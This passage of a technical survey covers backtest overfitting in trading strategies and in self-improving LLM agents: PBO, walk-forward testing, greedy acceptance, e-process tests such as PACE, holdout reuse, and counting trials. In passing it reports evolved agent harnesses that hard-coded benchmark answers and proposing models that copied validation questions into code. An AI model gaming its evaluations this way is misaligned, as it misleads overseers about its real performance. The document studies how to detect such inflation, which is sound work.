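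The large number of splits also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Bailey and colleagues put the estimation error with 16 blocks below one percentage point, but their formula treats the splits as independent. The splits all come from one history, and two halves chosen at random share four of their eight blocks on average, so the real uncertainty is much larger. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method's designers for neglecting how strongly the test sets are correlated.

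### How to read the result

If every trial is worthless and independent, the winner is equally likely to land anywhere in the test ranking, so the PBO averages 50 percent. Bailey and colleagues searched 8,800 seasonal trading rules on 1,000 days of random prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55 percent. They then added a real effect to the first days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13 percent.

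Their simulations also produced values close to 100 percent, but this was an artifact of adjusting each worthless series so that its Sharpe ratio over the full record was exactly zero. That adjustment forces any strategy that did well in one half of the record to do badly in the other.

Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting strategies when the PBO is above 5 percent. That threshold needs care because the PBO depends only on ranks. If all the candidates are good and nearly equal, the winner's rank depends mostly on chance and the PBO is high, even though any of them would make money. If most candidates are terrible, a mediocre winner can stay above the median in every split, which gives a PBO of zero.

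Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, ran into the second problem when using language models to search for trading strategies. In a search with 102 trials, the PBO was 0.01, yet the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 in 2017–2021 to 0.18 in 2022–2025. The winner had kept its rank, but among mostly losing strategies. Another model's search over the same period had a PBO of 0.51, and its winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33. In a search across 39 exchange-traded funds, the PBO was 0.80 and the winner's ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23. Gencay credits the PBO with predicting this last failure. But all three winners did much worse later, whether the PBO was low or high, so these searches give little evidence that the PBO can be used to distinguish good winners from bad ones.

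The same splits also show how often the winner loses money on the test blocks, which Bailey and colleagues call the probability of loss. It would be worth reporting beside the PBO, since a strategy that beats the median can still lose money.

### An agent's library of rules

An agent can build the same table for its rules, with a column for each rule, a row for each task in date order, and a 1 for success or a 0 for failure in each cell. For example, if it runs all 40 of its database rules on the same 160 questions, it can divide the questions into 16 blocks of ten. In each split, it then chooses a rule using 80 questions and tests it on the other 80. Rules will often tie, so the agent should decide in advance how to break ties. It should also run the questions with no rule and count how many splits have the chosen rule doing worse than no rule on the test blocks.

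CSCV requires all trials to share the same rows. Investors meet this condition easily because they can run any strategy on the same old prices. Many skill libraries don't meet it, because an agent that writes a rule in the third week scores it only on later tasks. Suppose a worthless rule is scored only on easy questions, which the agent gets right 80 percent of the time with or without it. A good rule is scored on hard questions and raises success from 30 to 50 percent. The worthless rule wins on both the selection blocks and the test blocks because its questions are easy in both. The PBO would be near zero, and the agent would keep the wrong rule with extra confidence. Rerunning both rules on the same tasks solves this.

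The table also has to contain the right trials. Leaving out rules that failed early makes the PBO too low, and adding rules that could never work has a similar effect, because the winner is then compared with weaker rules. If an agent refines a rule over many rounds, using each score to decide the next change, Bailey and colleagues would enter only the final version. That is reasonable for comparing finished rules. But if the agent refined the rule on all 160 questions, the rule has been fitted to the test blocks as well as the selection blocks, and no split of those questions will reveal this.

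### When the blocks are out of order

CSCV uses every choice of blocks, so in many splits it selects the best performer on later data and tests it on earlier data. In the small example, one split selected Z on blocks C and D and tested it on A and B. This is harmless in a stationary environment, but after a structural break it can hide that a rule has stopped working.

Suppose an agent has 16 months of results for 40 rules, with 100 tasks a month. One rule raised success from 50 to 70 percent for 12 months, until a system change made it useless. The other 39 never helped. Any half of the record contains eight months, at most four of them after the change, so the rule averages at least 60 percent on every half. The luckiest worthless rule should reach about 54 percent. The first rule therefore ranks first in practically every selection and every test, and the probability of backtest overfitting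 (PBO) is close to zero, even though the rule has not helped for four months. If the change had made the rule harmful, with only 30 percent success in those four months, the PBO would still be only about 7 percent.

Bailey and colleagues warn that their method can't account for a structural break outside the dataset. In this example, it also misses a break inside the dataset.

Studies of real data confirm that the order matters. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) compared methods for estimating how accurate a forecasting model will be. Cross-validation gave the best estimates on 31 stationary series but was among the worst methods on 31 non-stationary series, where the best methods tested the model on data from after the training period.

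*Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) found a more uneven effect in multi-year field trials when it checked whether a model's explanations held up on other data. It measured agreement by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. For the general effect of the environment, agreement was 0.79 with random splits and 0.83 when the test data always came later. For interactions between genotype and environment, agreement fell from 0.51 with random splits to 0.30 with later test data. Many agent lessons are also about a special combination of conditions, so random splits may make them look much more durable than they are.

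### Walk-forward and purged validation

Walk-forward testing keeps the data in date order. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) credits Pardo with pioneering it in finance. The investor chooses a strategy using months 1 to 8 and records its result in month 9. The investor then adds month 9 to the data, chooses again, and records the result in month 10, repeating this each month. For the agent with 16 months of results, the winning rule would score about 70 percent in months 9 to 12 and 50 percent in months 13 to 16. The 60 percent average still looks good, but reading the scores in order reveals the drop after month 12.

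Walk-forward testing has a drawback. It tests on each month only once, so the investor sees a single path through history. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) argues for a combinatorial method on the grounds that walk-forward testing validates a strategy in only one market situation. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that some such tradeoff is unavoidable. If training data always come before test data, the share of the record in the smallest training set plus the share used for testing can't exceed 1. An investor who wants to test on three quarters of the record must make the first choice on the remaining quarter. K-fold cross-validation, which tests on each of k blocks in turn and trains on all the others, avoids this limit only by training on data from after the test.

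Training on dates close to the test dates can also leak the answers. Suppose a model predicts the return over the next 20 days. The outcomes for Monday and Tuesday share 19 of those days, so training on Tuesday's outcome reveals most of Monday's. Purging removes training records whose outcomes overlap with those in the test block, and an embargo also removes records from a short period after the block. Li measured the leak on random returns, which no model can predict. The forecasts appeared to have a correlation of 0.32 with the outcomes under five-fold validation on shuffled days, but only 0.004 when the folds were unbroken blocks of days. An agent faces a similar leak when several questions concern the same customer account, so it should keep those questions in the same block.

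Purging and embargoes don't solve the problem of structural breaks. Only walk-forward methods reproduce the way a model is used in practice. As Li points out, a model trained on data from after the test has already been exposed to the conditions of the test period, which never happens in real use.

A lesson can still pass a walk-forward test by luck. López de Prado warns in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (2017) that anyone who keeps repeating a test on the same data will probably make a false discovery, even if each test is walk-forward.

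An investor or agent must also decide how much weight to give each period. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, tested this on 50 years of US earnings data. Education replaced sex as the best single predictor of pay in 1983, and equal weights were slow to pick up the change. On flight delays, where the best predictor changed with the seasons, equal weights did best once there were at least 250 flights a month, and relying on the latest period meant reacting to changes that didn't last.

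### What happened to 888 trading algorithms

All of these methods reuse old data, but algorithms from Quantopian, an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms, could be compared with their later results. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 of them, each with at least six months of out-of-sample results. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025).

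Volatility and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) predicted later performance better, as did signs of how the author had built the portfolio, such as hedging. A machine-learning model that combined many backtest features reached an R² of 0.17 on algorithms it had not seen. A portfolio of algorithms selected using the model also did better out of sample than a portfolio of those with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios.

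Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more an author had backtested a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest. The winner's curse predicts this, although authors with weak ideas may also run more backtests.

The tiny R² is probably due partly to noise, not only to overfitting. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so the later results are very noisy. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, comparing five-year backtests with six months of new data would give an R² of only about 0.06, even without overfitting. Volatility is much easier to measure, because a few months of daily returns give a fairly good estimate.

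No direct replication seems to exist. The closest later study is by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), discussed in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*. The study compared backtests with live results for about 215 strategies promoted by investment banks. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio was 73 percent, and the fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Markets may have changed after the banks launched these strategies, which would explain part of the fall. The gap between complex and simple strategies suggests overfitting more strongly, since a complex strategy has more settings to tune.

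## When a self-improving agent should accept a change to itself

Backtests usually compare finished strategies, but a self-improving agent has to choose many times, and each choice affects what it proposes next. The agent writes a few changes to its own instructions, scores each new version on a small selection set, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this rule greedy acceptance and describes it as nearly universal among self-evolving agents.

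### Keeping whatever scores higher

Scores from this procedure are usually too high. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), language models tried to improve another agent's harness. In 115 of 162 runs, the final version's test score was lower than the best validation score seen during the search. Luck may not explain the whole gap, because the validation tasks may have been easier in some runs. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), an optimiser considered 20 edits for a question-answering task and accepted one. That edit raised the selection score from 62.0 to 77.6 on a 100-point scale, but the score on held-out questions fell by 3.2 points. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) chose its best harness on 10 validation tasks and found no significant gain on 34 held-out ones, although so few tasks would reveal only a large gain.

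An agent that tries four rewrites a round for 20 rounds runs 80 tests of whether a change helps, all on the same tasks. It keeps every change that passes, without correcting for the number of tests. The earlier formula for the best of N chance results assumes that the candidates were listed in advance. Here the agent writes new candidates after seeing how the old ones scored, so luck can inflate the best score by far more than the formula predicts.

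*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on machine-learning competitions. A competitor repeatedly submits random yes-or-no answers to hidden test questions, sees the score for each submission, and combines by majority vote all those that scored at least 50 percent. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission should score about 52.6 percent and the combined one about 61 percent, though neither would do better than chance on other questions. For k submissions and n questions, the gain over 50 percent from luck grows roughly with √(ln k / n) for the best single submission and with √(k/n) for the combined one.

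A milder version of this problem occurs when an agent reads which tasks it failed and writes its next instruction to fix them. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) varied how much feedback the model proposing changes received. The average gap between validation and held-out accuracy was 2.0 points for models that saw no question text and 3.2 points for those with the richest feedback. The share of a validation advantage that carried over to held-out tasks fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Models that saw the questions also quoted them in their code more often than chance would explain.

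### How much of a measured gain to believe

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model one round of greedy acceptance. The agent writes K rewrites of its current version. Each rewrite changes true accuracy by some amount, and these true effects follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If most rewrites do harm, μ is negative. The agent doesn't see the true effect. It sees

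measured gain = true effect + shared error + individual error

The shared error arises because the agent compares every rewrite with the same current version on the same tasks. If the current version was lucky on those tasks, all the rewrites look worse than they are. The individual error comes from each rewrite's own luck. The standard deviations of these two errors, c and e respectively, both shrink with the square root of the number of tasks.

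The shared error moves all the rewrites together, so it can't change their order. How far to trust a rewrite's lead over the average rewrite in its round therefore depends only on s and e, through the shrinkage factor:

h = s² / (s² + e²)

If h is 0.5, half of the measured lead should be real. To estimate the gain over the current version, the agent also needs to know how good rewrites usually are. With m as the average measured gain in the round, the expected true gain is

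μ + h · (measured gain − m) + s² / (s² + e² + K·c²) · (m − μ)

Suppose the current instructions solve 8 of 16 tasks and four rewrites solve 12, 9, 8 and 7. Their measured gains are 25, 6.25, 0 and −6.25 percentage points, which average 6.25. Let s be 7 points, c and e both 6.85 points, and μ −9 points, all plausible values for later rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments. Then h is 49 / (49 + 46.9), or 0.51. The best rewrite leads the average by 18.75 points, and multiplying by h gives about 9.6 points that should be real. The last term adds 2.6 points, so the expected gain is −9 + 9.6 + 2.6, or about 3 points, compared with the measured 25. If the best rewrite had solved 10 tasks, a greedy agent would still have accepted it because its measured gain was 12.5 points, but the agent should have expected to lose about 2 points.

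With 256 tasks, e falls to 1.7 points and h rises to 0.94, so the agent can believe nearly all of a measured lead.

Hu and Tang checked the model against 72 changes that agents accepted in their first round, before they had reused the selection set. With 16 selection items, the measured gains overstated the held-out gains by 9.1 points on average, and the model's estimate was 9.0. The agreement was much worse in individual settings. In one, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the model's estimate was 7.0. The model is therefore better suited to estimating a procedure's average bias than to correcting a single score.

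### What happened over whole runs

In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small language models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters) rewrote their own instructions over 20 rounds, with four rewrites per round. The models sorted questions by the type of answer sought (TREC), sorted customers' messages to a bank (Banking77) or solved school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang ran each acceptance rule eight times per setting and measured true progress on 600 held-out items. They pre-registered their hypotheses and tests before the first run.

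In separate runs that scored every rewrite on held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on TREC. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the setting. Using a stronger model to propose rewrites barely changed these figures.

The table gives the pre-registered results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. Overstatement here is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy.

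| Setting | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 items, final selection scores were 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set clearly improved the agents only on TREC. On Banking77 with 16 items, selection scores rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

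The same problem appeared when a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from instructions that already worked well. Over eight runs on TREC with 16 items, its selection score rose by 14.8 points while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the selection score rose by 6.0 points and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 points.

Reusing the same items can also keep a version that scored well by luck in place over a better one. Suppose the current version solves 60 percent of tasks overall but happened to solve 12 of the 16 in the selection set. A rewrite that solves 70 percent overall should solve about 11 of the 16, so it will probably be rejected. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is weaker if the rewrite is similar enough to the current version to get lucky on the same items.

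Their results fit lock-in but don't prove it. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes that replaced a previously selected version were 5.2 points too high, while the model for fresh items predicted 9.7. A smaller overestimate would be expected if challengers had to beat a score already inflated by luck. It is unclear how much real improvement the agents missed, because nearly all the later rewrites that seemed to help did so by less than 1.8 points, about the error of the held-out measurement.

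Lock-in may help when most rewrites are harmful. In one exploratory setting with 64 items, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set every round. Over three runs, the agents accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but their held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are too few to establish that lock-in helped.

### PACE and testing by betting

ZayxShawn's proposed replacement for greedy acceptance, PACE, treats each decision as a series of bets:

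1. Run the current version and the proposed version on the same task.
2. Discard the result if both succeed or both fail.
3. Start with a wealth of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the proposed version succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the current version does.
4. Accept the proposed version as soon as wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, keep the current version.

Pairing runs both versions on the same tasks, so neither can score higher by getting easier ones. The multipliers come from betting half the current wealth on each task where the two versions' results differ.

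If the proposed version is no better, it wins an untied task at most half the time. At exactly half, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5) / 2, or 1, so wealth stays the same on average. If we test many such changes and stop each test when its wealth reaches 20, the average wealth across tests stays at 1. If more than one test in 20 reached 20, those tests alone would push the average above 1. So at most 5 percent of the tests can ever reach 20, a result known as Ville's inequality.

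This bound holds however often the agent checks the results. An ordinary test doesn't have this guarantee, because checking its p-value after every task gives the agent many chances to stop at a lucky moment. Wealth here is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that an agent may check after every observation without raising the error rate above the chosen level.

Eight straight wins are enough for acceptance, because 1.5^8 is 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20, while 1.5^7 is only 17.1. One loss raises the requirement to ten wins. If a version wins a share p of untied tasks, the logarithm of wealth changes by an average of p · ln 1.5 + (1 − p) · ln 0.5 per untied task. At p = 0.7 this is 0.076, so reaching ln 20, or 3.0, takes roughly 40 untied tasks. If the two versions differ on a quarter of all tasks, confirming the resulting improvement of 10 percentage points takes about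 160 tasks.

The average change is zero at p = 0.63. Below that, wealth tends to shrink even if the new version is better. A version that wins 60 percent of untied tasks would pass less than half the time, even with unlimited tasks. Betting a fifth of the wealth instead of half would let wealth grow at that win rate, but the version would need about 150 untied tasks to pass.

ZayxShawn tested PACE with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 40 tasks to decide which changes to accept and 120 separate tasks to audit the results. In one experiment, with five runs per model, the agent started with a planted harmful instruction that it could remove for a large gain. Greedy acceptance made three or more changes per run on average, and 30 to 42 percent of them failed to raise audit accuracy. PACE made one change per run and kept the large gain. With the 1.5B model, both rules ended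 with a gain of 57 points. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points with a standard deviation of 4 across runs, while greedy acceptance gained 54 with a standard deviation of 30. When the planted instruction lowered accuracy by only about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 points and greedy acceptance recovered all 18.

In another experiment, with three runs per model, no large improvement was available and the agents' answers were partly random. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE averaged fewer than one. The weakest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance. Of the greedy changes, 72 to 100 percent counted as false, but this included changes that left audit accuracy the same. All of the 3B model's greedy changes counted as false, yet its accuracy was no lower at the end than at the start.

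### Why fewer false acceptances may not make a better agent

Hu and Tang also tested three alternatives to greedy acceptance in their pre-registered runs. The first, the one-sided McNemar test, counted wins and losses on untied tasks and accepted a change if the p-value was below 5 percent. The second, select-then-confirm, picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used the shrinkage model, with μ and s estimated from a pilot study.

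None of these rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule ended an average of 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. The McNemar test ended 7.4 points behind on TREC with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points behind with the 7B model.

The two papers largely agree on false acceptances. In Hu and Tang's 32 greedy runs with 16 items, the agents made 69 changes, 19 of which lowered held-out accuracy. With the McNemar test, they made only three changes, none of them harmful. But they also rejected most of the early rewrites that would have helped, and on TREC the gains from those rewrites far outweighed the damage from harmful changes.

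The experiments also differ in ways that favour different rules. ZayxShawn's planted instruction created an improvement so large that even a strict test would very likely detect it. In the experiment with partly random answers, the same prompt could score differently each time, so greedy acceptance could keep accepting changes that scored higher only by chance. Hu and Tang's models gave nearly deterministic answers and the researchers stored each version's scores, so a version that scored high by luck kept that score and blocked later changes.

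The pre-registered study did not include PACE, which Hu and Tang tested only on single decisions, each with newly drawn items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02. With 128 items, greedy acceptance raised it by 0.50 points and PACE by 0.43. Their exploratory whole runs used another e-process, whose bets adapt to earlier results. On TREC with 64 items, this e-process gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model and 5.9 with the 7B model, compared with 17.8 and 15.4 for greedy acceptance. On Banking77, it accepted nothing and avoided a 3.6-point loss with the 1.5B model. Each whole-run figure comes from only three runs.

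An agent with crude instructions and large, easy gains still available has good reason to accept changes readily, preferably with a larger selection set. A strict rule makes more sense once the agent works well and most rewrites do harm, or when a bad change would be hard to undo. When Hu and Tang started from good instructions, only 5 percent of TREC rewrites helped, but they ran only greedy acceptance from that start, so they did not test whether a strict rule would have done better.

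### Limiting errors over a whole run

PACE's 5 percent limit on the chance of accepting a worthless change applies to one fixed proposal, tested on tasks that did not shape it. Hu and Tang point out that the limit fails if the agent first picks the best of several rewrites or keeps reusing the tasks to guide new ones. Even if the limit holds for each test, an agent that tests 80 worthless changes could expect to accept up to four of them.

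*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of accepting even one non-improving change in the whole run. It divides an error budget d among the tests, for example by allowing the kth test an error rate of d / (k(k + 1)). These rates never add up to more than d, however long the run. With d at 5 percent, the first test requires a wealth of 40 and the tenth a wealth of 2,200. With PACE's bets, that means 10 straight wins for the first test and 19 for the tenth, so real improvements become harder to accept as the run continues.

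This method also needs valid new evidence for every test. The agent must finalize the proposal before it draws the confirmation tasks. An agent with a steady supply of work may have enough new tasks, provided it can tell which version did better on them. The agent can also draw tasks at random from a fixed pool, but then the guarantee covers only performance on that pool.

Online false-discovery control is less strict. Like the BHY method, it limits the expected share of acceptances that are bad, but it handles decisions that arrive one at a time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies it in a method called TRUST. Suppose an agent must keep this share below 10 percent over 20 rounds and gives each round an equal part of the budget, 0.5 percent. The first test is then run at 0.5 percent, which requires a wealth of 200. After four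 acceptances, one more mistake would be a smaller share of the total, so the same part of the budget allows a test at 2.5 percent, which requires a wealth of only 40. TRUST also uses a language model to shift some of the budget toward proposals that look promising.

Across three benchmarks and two models, 45.6 percent of the changes accepted under greedy acceptance brought no improvement, compared with 2.8 percent under TRUST. TRUST also had the highest average final gain of the rules compared, at 24.8 points. This is better evidence for strict rules than Hu and Tang found, though the tasks, models and tests all differ. ZayxShawn had less success with another version of online false-discovery control, which missed the planted improvement entirely at its strictest setting.

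TRUST can reuse validation tasks, but only by assuming a limit on how much reuse inflates a score. The agent can't check that limit directly, and the guarantee fails if the true inflation is larger. The guarantee also doesn't cover losses smaller than a tolerance the user sets, so a series of small losses could add up. Like the other guarantees here, it assumes that tasks keep coming from the same distribution.

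In general, an agent must trade off accepting changes that don't improve it against rejecting changes that do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when proposals can refer to themselves and evaluation is unbounded, no procedure that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject every other change. If the tests and the number of proposals are finite, exhaustive checking can do both, but only for improvements in the score those tests measure.

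An agent can get more from a limited number of tasks by choosing ones likely to expose a bad lesson. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies each lesson temporarily and tests it on three groups of tasks: some where it should help, some that look similar but where it may not apply, and some that the agent already solves. For the billing rule, a look-alike question might ask where the company shipped a parcel, because the billing country could be the wrong answer. If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable group of cases, the agent narrows it once and tests it again. Only 3.6 percent of the lessons accepted this way were harmful. The method needs an automatic way to check answers, and its results depend on how well the agent picks the difficult cases.

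### Protecting a held-out set that the agent reuses

Other methods let an agent consult the same held-out data repeatedly by limiting what it learns from them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes one such method, the reusable holdout. The agent may study a training set freely, but only an algorithm called Thresholdout can read the held-out set. For each candidate, Thresholdout compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, so the agent learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores.

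A demonstration of Thresholdout used 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and labels that no method could predict. An analyst kept the variables that seemed related to the labels in both sets, picked the 500 that looked most useful in the training set, and built a classifier from them. An ordinary held-out set made the classifier appear more than 63 percent accurate when its true accuracy was 50 percent, an error that Thresholdout prevented.

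Few agents have enough tasks to use Thresholdout. The number of overfitted candidates it can handle grows at most with the square of the held-out set's size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes. The proof also has large constants, so the theorem requires about 1.3 million held-out tasks to answer 80 queries to within 10 points with 95 percent confidence, even with a budget of one overfitted candidate. Dwork and colleagues' demonstration worked with looser settings, but the proof does not cover them.

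Giving the proposing model less information takes fewer resources. If it receives only yes or no for each of ten candidates, there are at most 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers. The chance that the next candidate has a misleading score is then at most 1,024 times what it would be without feedback. That is still a large factor, but detailed feedback allows far more sequences. *VERSE* (2026) uses the same reasoning to bound how far validation accuracy can exceed test accuracy when a model receives short summaries of its validation results. An agent can limit its own feedback by having a separate program score its changes and keep the questions private. The agent then has less to learn from its failures, unless it has other tasks to study.

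Blum and Hardt's Ladder needs no privacy budget. It shows a competitor a new score only if the submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The version with no settings to tune uses a margin of one standard error of the paired difference. On 16 tasks, a change with three wins, one loss and 12 ties would just miss this margin. A change with four wins and no losses would pass, but PACE would accept neither change.

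Any agent that can compare two versions on the same tasks can use this rule. However, the Ladder's guarantee applies to the accuracy of the best score shown, and it is weak for small task sets. The possible error grows with the cube root of (ln k)/n, for k submissions and n tasks. For 80 submissions, ignoring constants, this is about 0.10 with 4,000 tasks but 0.65 with 16, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

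### Measuring progress on unused tasks

Hu and Tang's practical remedy keeps the acceptance rule and corrects the agent's estimate of its progress. After 19 rounds, they scored the first and current versions on items not used for selection. The table compares this audit with other estimates over 151 runs that used 16 selection items. The average true gain in these runs was 6.2 points. "Typical error" means root-mean-square error.

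| Estimate of the total gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias, points | Typical error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Selection score after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit on 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit on 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The 64-item audit adds a tenth to the work of scoring the run's candidates. Shrinkage requires no extra scoring and removes most of the average bias, but it leaves large errors within individual settings because it can't remove luck that all the candidates share. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 90 studies of self-improvement and found that only 60 percent reported an evaluation independent of selection.

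The agent must not use audit items in its later choices, and the items should differ enough from the selection tasks to expose shortcuts. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found evolved harnesses that had hard-coded solutions to a benchmark's typical questions, so they also did well on held-out questions from the same benchmark.

An audit on 64 items has a typical error of about 6 points, so it can detect only the worst overstatements. Hu and Tang gave GEPA, a prompt optimiser, a good starting program for TREC and 16 validation items. The validation score rose by 25 points, but held-out accuracy rose by only 1.6. The audit would usually reveal a gap that large, but it couldn't show whether the 1.6-point gain was real. Hu and Tang estimate that confirming gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

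## Counting the trials of an automated strategy search

The deflated Sharpe ratio and the haircut both depend on the number of trials. A person who tests strategies by hand may remember roughly how many they tried. An agent can backtest a hundred in about an hour, delete the failures and report only the best one. Many of the hundred will be near-copies of one another, so they give fewer than a hundred separate chances of a lucky result. A language model also takes ideas such as momentum from published research, and the agent has no record of the failed attempts behind them.

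### What counts as a trial

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who tests four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times, for 60 runs in total. The paper uses it to show that the number of trials depends on how the researcher chooses the winner. Choosing the combination with the best average over its five runs means choosing among 12 candidates, while keeping the best single run means choosing among more, up to 60. Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary on one price history, but they don't correct for having picked the best combination.

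Published papers that report a count of trials often give the wrong number. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. Of these, 23 reported a count of trials without adjusting their results for it, and 13 of those counts covered only repeated runs of one configuration, typically three to five. Seven others did adjust their results. Xu and colleagues found no such adjustment in the 18 studies they reviewed.

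### Recording every trial

The trading searches by Gencay discussed earlier counted their trials automatically. The agent assembled each strategy from a fixed list of features and rules, and couldn't write code or run its own backtests. A single program ran every backtest and recorded the result in a ledger, so the agent couldn't leave out a failure.

The winner of the 102-trial search had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, which later fell to 0.18. If all 102 strategies had been worthless but their scores had the same spread, the best would still have been expected to reach 1.21. The winner's deflated Sharpe ratio was therefore 0.86, below the usual threshold of 0.95. The 95 percent interval for the later ratio of 0.18 ran from −0.80 to 1.14. The strategy earned 4.7 percent in 2022–2025, compared with 40.8 percent from holding the stocks.

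Gencay also ran five smaller searches of 18 trials each, and all five found the same family of strategies. All five winners made money in the later years, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none had a deflated Sharpe ratio above 0.29. Holding the stocks gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.60 over the same years, so these profits are weak evidence of skill. Because the five searches used the same prices and found the same family of strategies, they also provide much less evidence than five independent discoveries would.

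*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a ledger that is harder to alter. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. The program rejects near-copies of earlier strategies before backtesting them. These don't need to count as trials, because a strategy that has no score can't be selected for a lucky one. The program also allows only one use of the final held-out data. It records that use before opening the data, so they count as used even if the program crashes.

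In one of Zhang's campaigns, a language model proposed selling options that pay off unless a Nasdaq index fund falls too far that day.

| Stage | Trades | Sharpe ratio | Profit per trade, percent of the option spread's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 221 | 2.94 | 5.69 |
| Validation | 43 | 3.34 | 4.82 |
| Final held-out data | 72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

Zhang rejected the rule. The model had found it on its thirteenth run, so if the first twelve runs used the same data, their trials should be counted too. The market may also have changed, because the held-out data came from later months. A trial count can't distinguish such a change from luck.

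A ledger also can't show that a test was misleading for every candidate. In another campaign, Zhang tested 232 simple rules on exchange-traded funds, and four passed the first stage. Some of the four bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise. They passed because the funds mostly rose, whatever had happened in the previous 20 days. Zhang's remedy is to test each condition together with its opposite.

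### Effective trials

The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would give as much room for luck as the correlated ones actually run. A common estimate, the Kish size, is

N / (1 + (N − 1) · r)

where r is the average correlation between the trials' returns. If r is 0, the effective number is N, and if r is 1, it is one. With 100 trials, an average correlation of only 0.05 brings it down to 17.

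*Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a follow-up to the August study, measured how much the trials overlapped in searches of about 100 candidates. In a typical search, 42 to 69 percent of the candidates, depending on the setup, had returns with a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of an earlier candidate. The table gives several counts for these searches and the corresponding value of K, the expected best of N independent chance results, in standard deviations. The effective rank is a second estimate of independence, based on how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in the returns.

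| What is counted | Number | K |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial | about 100 | 2.53 |
| Distinct hypotheses | 22 to 44 | 1.94 to 2.23 |
| Kish size | 10 to 32 | 1.57 to 2.10 |
| Effective rank | 6 to 8 | 1.30 to 1.46 |

The often-quoted finding that 100 trials amounted to 6 to 8 independent ones is based on the effective rank, the lowest of these estimates. K is 1.39 at 7 trials, so replacing 100 with 7 lowers the threshold for luck by 45 percent.

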